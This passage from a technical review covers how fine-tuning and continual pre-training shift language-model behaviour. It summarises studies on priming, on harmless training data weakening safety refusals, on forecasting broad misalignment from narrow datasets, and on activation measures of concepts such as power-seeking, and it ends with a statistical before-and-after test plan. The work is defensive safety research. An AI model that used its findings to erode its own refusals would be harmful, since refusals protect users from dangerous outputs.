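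The fall in the instruction-following score from 25% to 14% is weak evidence. The scores for the original model and the two adapters match 7, 4 and 5 correct responses out of 28, so the test may have had only 28 prompts. If so, the fall is a difference of three prompts.

The gain in numerical answers is much larger. Over five seeds on Qwen3-8B, it exceeded the change in instruction-following by an average of 51 points, with a spread of 18. On another model, with a lower learning rate and LoRA on the attention matrices only, the difference was −4 points. Zou calls the mismatch recurrent but not universal, and suggests that training on instructions may have made the format of the answers more regular, which would help on a test scored by finding a final number in the answer. Whatever the cause, a developer can't rely on the name of a dataset or adapter to decide which abilities to test.

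### How one text spreads into other answers

The most direct evidence on how new text spreads through a model's knowledge comes from Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, and taught them to models one at a time. In each experiment, the text replaced one of the eight examples in a batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The other examples came from Wikipedia in continual pre-training, or were instructions with answers in fine-tuning.

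One text said that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming, and measure it as

average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

over a set of prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colour. A score of 100 means that the keyword became 100 times as probable on average. This can still be rare, since a probability that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has also grown a hundredfold. Prompts on different themes showed much less priming.

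The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the new text's keyword before training on that text. When this probability was below about 0.001, the text usually caused priming, and when it was higher, there was very little. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and in both kinds of training. In a fine-tuning run, showing the model a text three times, 20 batches apart, was enough to cause priming.

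To test whether a keyword's low probability causes priming, Sun and colleagues took 48 of the texts that caused the most priming and added intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. This reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. The result makes a causal link more likely, but the test isn't perfect because rewriting a text changes more than the keyword's probability.

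They also tried discarding the largest 8% of the parameter changes after training. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, while the model retained most of what it had learned. This fits the earlier finding that a few strong changes can cause much of the damage, but the researchers don't know why it works.

A developer could compute these probabilities for a whole corpus in one forward pass. But this check would flag much of the useful material in an unfamiliar field or dialect, as a perplexity filter does. It is better suited to finding odd statements that a small corpus repeats. Nobody has shown that it predicts the combined effect of millions of texts.

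### Which examples weaken refusals?

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning sign in the gradient. For each training example, they computed the length of its loss gradient on the original model, which measures how strongly the example would push the weights. They then fine-tuned two chat models on different sets of 3,000 examples from the same 15,000 harmless instructions. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

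| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Chosen at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Examples with large gradients caused the largest rise in harmful answers, but random examples still caused a rise half to two-thirds as large.

The researchers also used rank-32 LoRA to fine-tune models on four datasets in turn, training on a fifth of the examples in each batch, chosen by their gradients. Averaged over the sequence, this selection lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama. Average scores on the new tasks were about the same or slightly higher. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The selection increased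 compute by 51%.

Bach and colleagues argue that the kind of example matters, not just the size of the gradient, because capping the gradients during training helped very little. That test is weaker than it looks because Adam-family optimizers divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels much of the effect of a cap.

Many of the risky examples had very short answers, unlike a chat model's usual long ones. Raw text has no such answers, and filtering it by gradient could again remove what the model is supposed to learn.

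### Forecasts from a whole dataset

A dataset can also cause harm that isn't apparent from any single example. In fine-tuning experiments, narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or poor advice, have made models misbehave on unrelated questions, even when the adapter was very small. A rank-1 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only 8,192 trainable parameters, which is too few to store many facts but perhaps enough to strengthen a general tendency the model already has.

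*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting this kind of broad misalignment before fine-tuning starts. Its results suggest that many failures can be forecast, but according to the paper, the forecasts need more work before they can reliably guide the choice of training data. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, on datasets of 1,000 examples.

Another method averages the model's internal activations over the candidate training data, then adds that average to the original model's activations as it answers test questions. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) applied this to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and predicted that one unintended behaviour would appear in 23.2% of answers. After fine-tuning, it appeared in 63.4%. The forecast badly underestimated the size of the change but still gave a useful warning, since filters based on keywords or meaning had predicted no change. On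 two smaller models, forecasting took between a tenth and just over a quarter of the GPU time of LoRA training. The developer still has to choose which behaviour to test for.

### Changes inside the trained model

Elcock and colleagues also checked whether changes in behaviour go with changes inside the network. For each of seven concepts, such as refusal or power-seeking, they ran pairs of contrasting examples through the model before and after training, and each time measured the distance between the average activations of the two groups.

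Changes in the distance correlated with changes in behaviour for every concept, with correlations ranging from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. Judging by the confidence intervals, each correlation is based on only about 20 trained models or checkpoints, all descended from four original models, so these estimates are less certain than they look.

This measurement is more useful for detecting a change in behaviour than for predicting one, because the developer has to train the model first. It could still give an early warning during a long training run. The developer would have to calibrate it for each concept, since a shrinking distance was associated with higher scores for some behaviours and lower scores for others.

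The researchers also added a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities. On two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.7 to 2.3 points across 112 combinations of model, training subject and detailed measure. The penalty reduced improvements as well as harm, and this kind of penalty can also limit new learning.

A similar penalty had little effect in Bach and colleagues' LoRA experiments. The success rate of harmful requests fell only from 36.7% to 33.5% on Qwen2.5, and rose slightly on Qwen3. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, since the weakest penalty in the other study lowered the average change only to 4.3 points.

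### Would a second run give the same result?

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models with different seeds for each combination of base model and fine-tuning dataset. Harmfulness rose in every combination, so the direction of the change was predictable, but its size was less predictable. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

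Few studies make this check because training large models is expensive, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which repeated its own fine-tuning with three seeds. Elcock and colleagues trained one model per setting, so some of their 60 changes might not recur in a second run.

Updates that use less compute are easier to repeat. At best, three rank-16 LoRA runs, each on a billion tokens, together take about a tenth of the GPU time of a single full update on 20 billion tokens.

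Variation between runs matters most when a developer wants to recommend a recipe or use a small pilot run to plan a larger one. A developer who only intends to release one finished model can test that model directly.

### Changed answers behind a steady score

An average score can stay steady while many individual answers change, so *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures both the average score and the consistency of individual predictions. It finds considerable variation in both.

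Continual pre-training can also change many individual answers while barely changing overall accuracy. Öncel and colleagues updated models on recent web pages and counted the answers that changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on 13,442 true-or-false questions about older news fell by 0.3 points, but 8.2% of its answers went from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, which is about 1,100 questions in each direction. On questions about newer news, 30% of its answers changed, for a net gain of 1.9 points.

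Across 191 combinations of model and training setting, those that corrected more wrong answers also tended to make more correct answers wrong. The fitted line implies about 0.6 extra answers lost for each extra one gained. But some of the counts are doubtful. For OLMo2-7B on older news, they imply that accuracy rose by 16.7 points, while the paper's accuracy table shows a rise of about 7. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts match the table.

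Guessing could account for most of these changes, so many of the answers might also change between two identical runs. Llama-3.1-8B got about 26% of the true-or-false questions wrong both before and after the update. Under Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing, another 26% of its original answers were lucky guesses, and about 26% of those would turn wrong by chance. Chance would therefore turn 6.8% of all answers from right to wrong, and the same share from wrong to right. Subtracting these leaves only 1.7% of answers that changed from right to wrong and 1.4% that changed from wrong to right.

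This correction probably overstates the role of chance, because the updated model started from the old weights and may repeat many of its old guesses.

A second run would better show whether the same answers change each time. The two updated models would agree on every question if both runs changed the same answers, and would disagree on about 28% if each run changed a random 16.7%. Öncel and colleagues retrained two other models but published only the overall scores.

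### How many questions does a test need?

The uncertainty in a before-and-after comparison depends on how many answers changed. If a share b of the answers turned wrong and a share c turned right on n questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√((b + c − (c − b)²) / n).

With 1,000 questions and the shares for Llama-3.1-8B on older news, the standard error is √(0.167/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about ±2.5 points, so a test of this size could easily miss a real fall of one point. Detecting a one-point fall four times out of five would take about 13,000 questions.

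Asking the same questions before and after training makes a change in accuracy much easier to detect. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 74%, the standard error of the change would be 2.0 points. With the same questions, when gains and losses are similar in number, the standard error of the net change is roughly the square root of the number of changed answers. If 167 answers changed, it is about 13 questions, so 100 losses and 67 gains, a net loss of 33, would be a clear decline.

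A score can change by too little to detect, so Elcock and colleagues count it as unchanged only if the data rule out a change of more than 5 points in either direction. In the example with 1,000 questions, the measured change would have to be under about 2.9 points to pass, and with 250 questions, under 0.8.

A test can miss rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.01. A perfect result on 300 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. For n prompts, the limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts without a failure.

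These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. Even a very large English test would have missed the toxicity that Li and Lee found in Chinese. Ten rewordings of one request also give less information than ten separate requests.

### A before-and-after test plan

1. Before training, list the abilities and behaviours that the model must keep. Include refusals, truthfulness, output language and instruction-following, even if the new text has nothing to do with them. Write prompts in the languages of both the users and the new text.
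2. Decide how large a loss is acceptable, and choose the number of questions to match. About 1,000 per ability will reveal a change of several points. For serious failures, use 3,000 or more prompts.
3. Run the old model and save every answer. Have it always choose the most probable token, so that random sampling doesn't look like a change.
4. If the budget allows, train a small pilot with two or three seeds and compare the answers. This shows how much of the change is likely to recur.
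5. Run the updated model on the same prompts with the same settings. Count gains and losses separately, and read some of the lost answers to see whether the model lacks the knowledge or only uses a different format.
6. Repeat any worrying result on fresh questions. With 60 separate scores and a 5% threshold, about three will look significant by chance even if nothing has changed.

Running the tests takes little compute. Generating 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each takes about 0.1% of the operations needed for a full update of the same model on a billion tokens, though generation uses the hardware less efficiently. Writing good prompts and grading the answers will probably take more effort.

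The developer should also keep the old model. With LoRA, switching off the adapter restores that model exactly, as long as nobody has merged the adapter into the weights.
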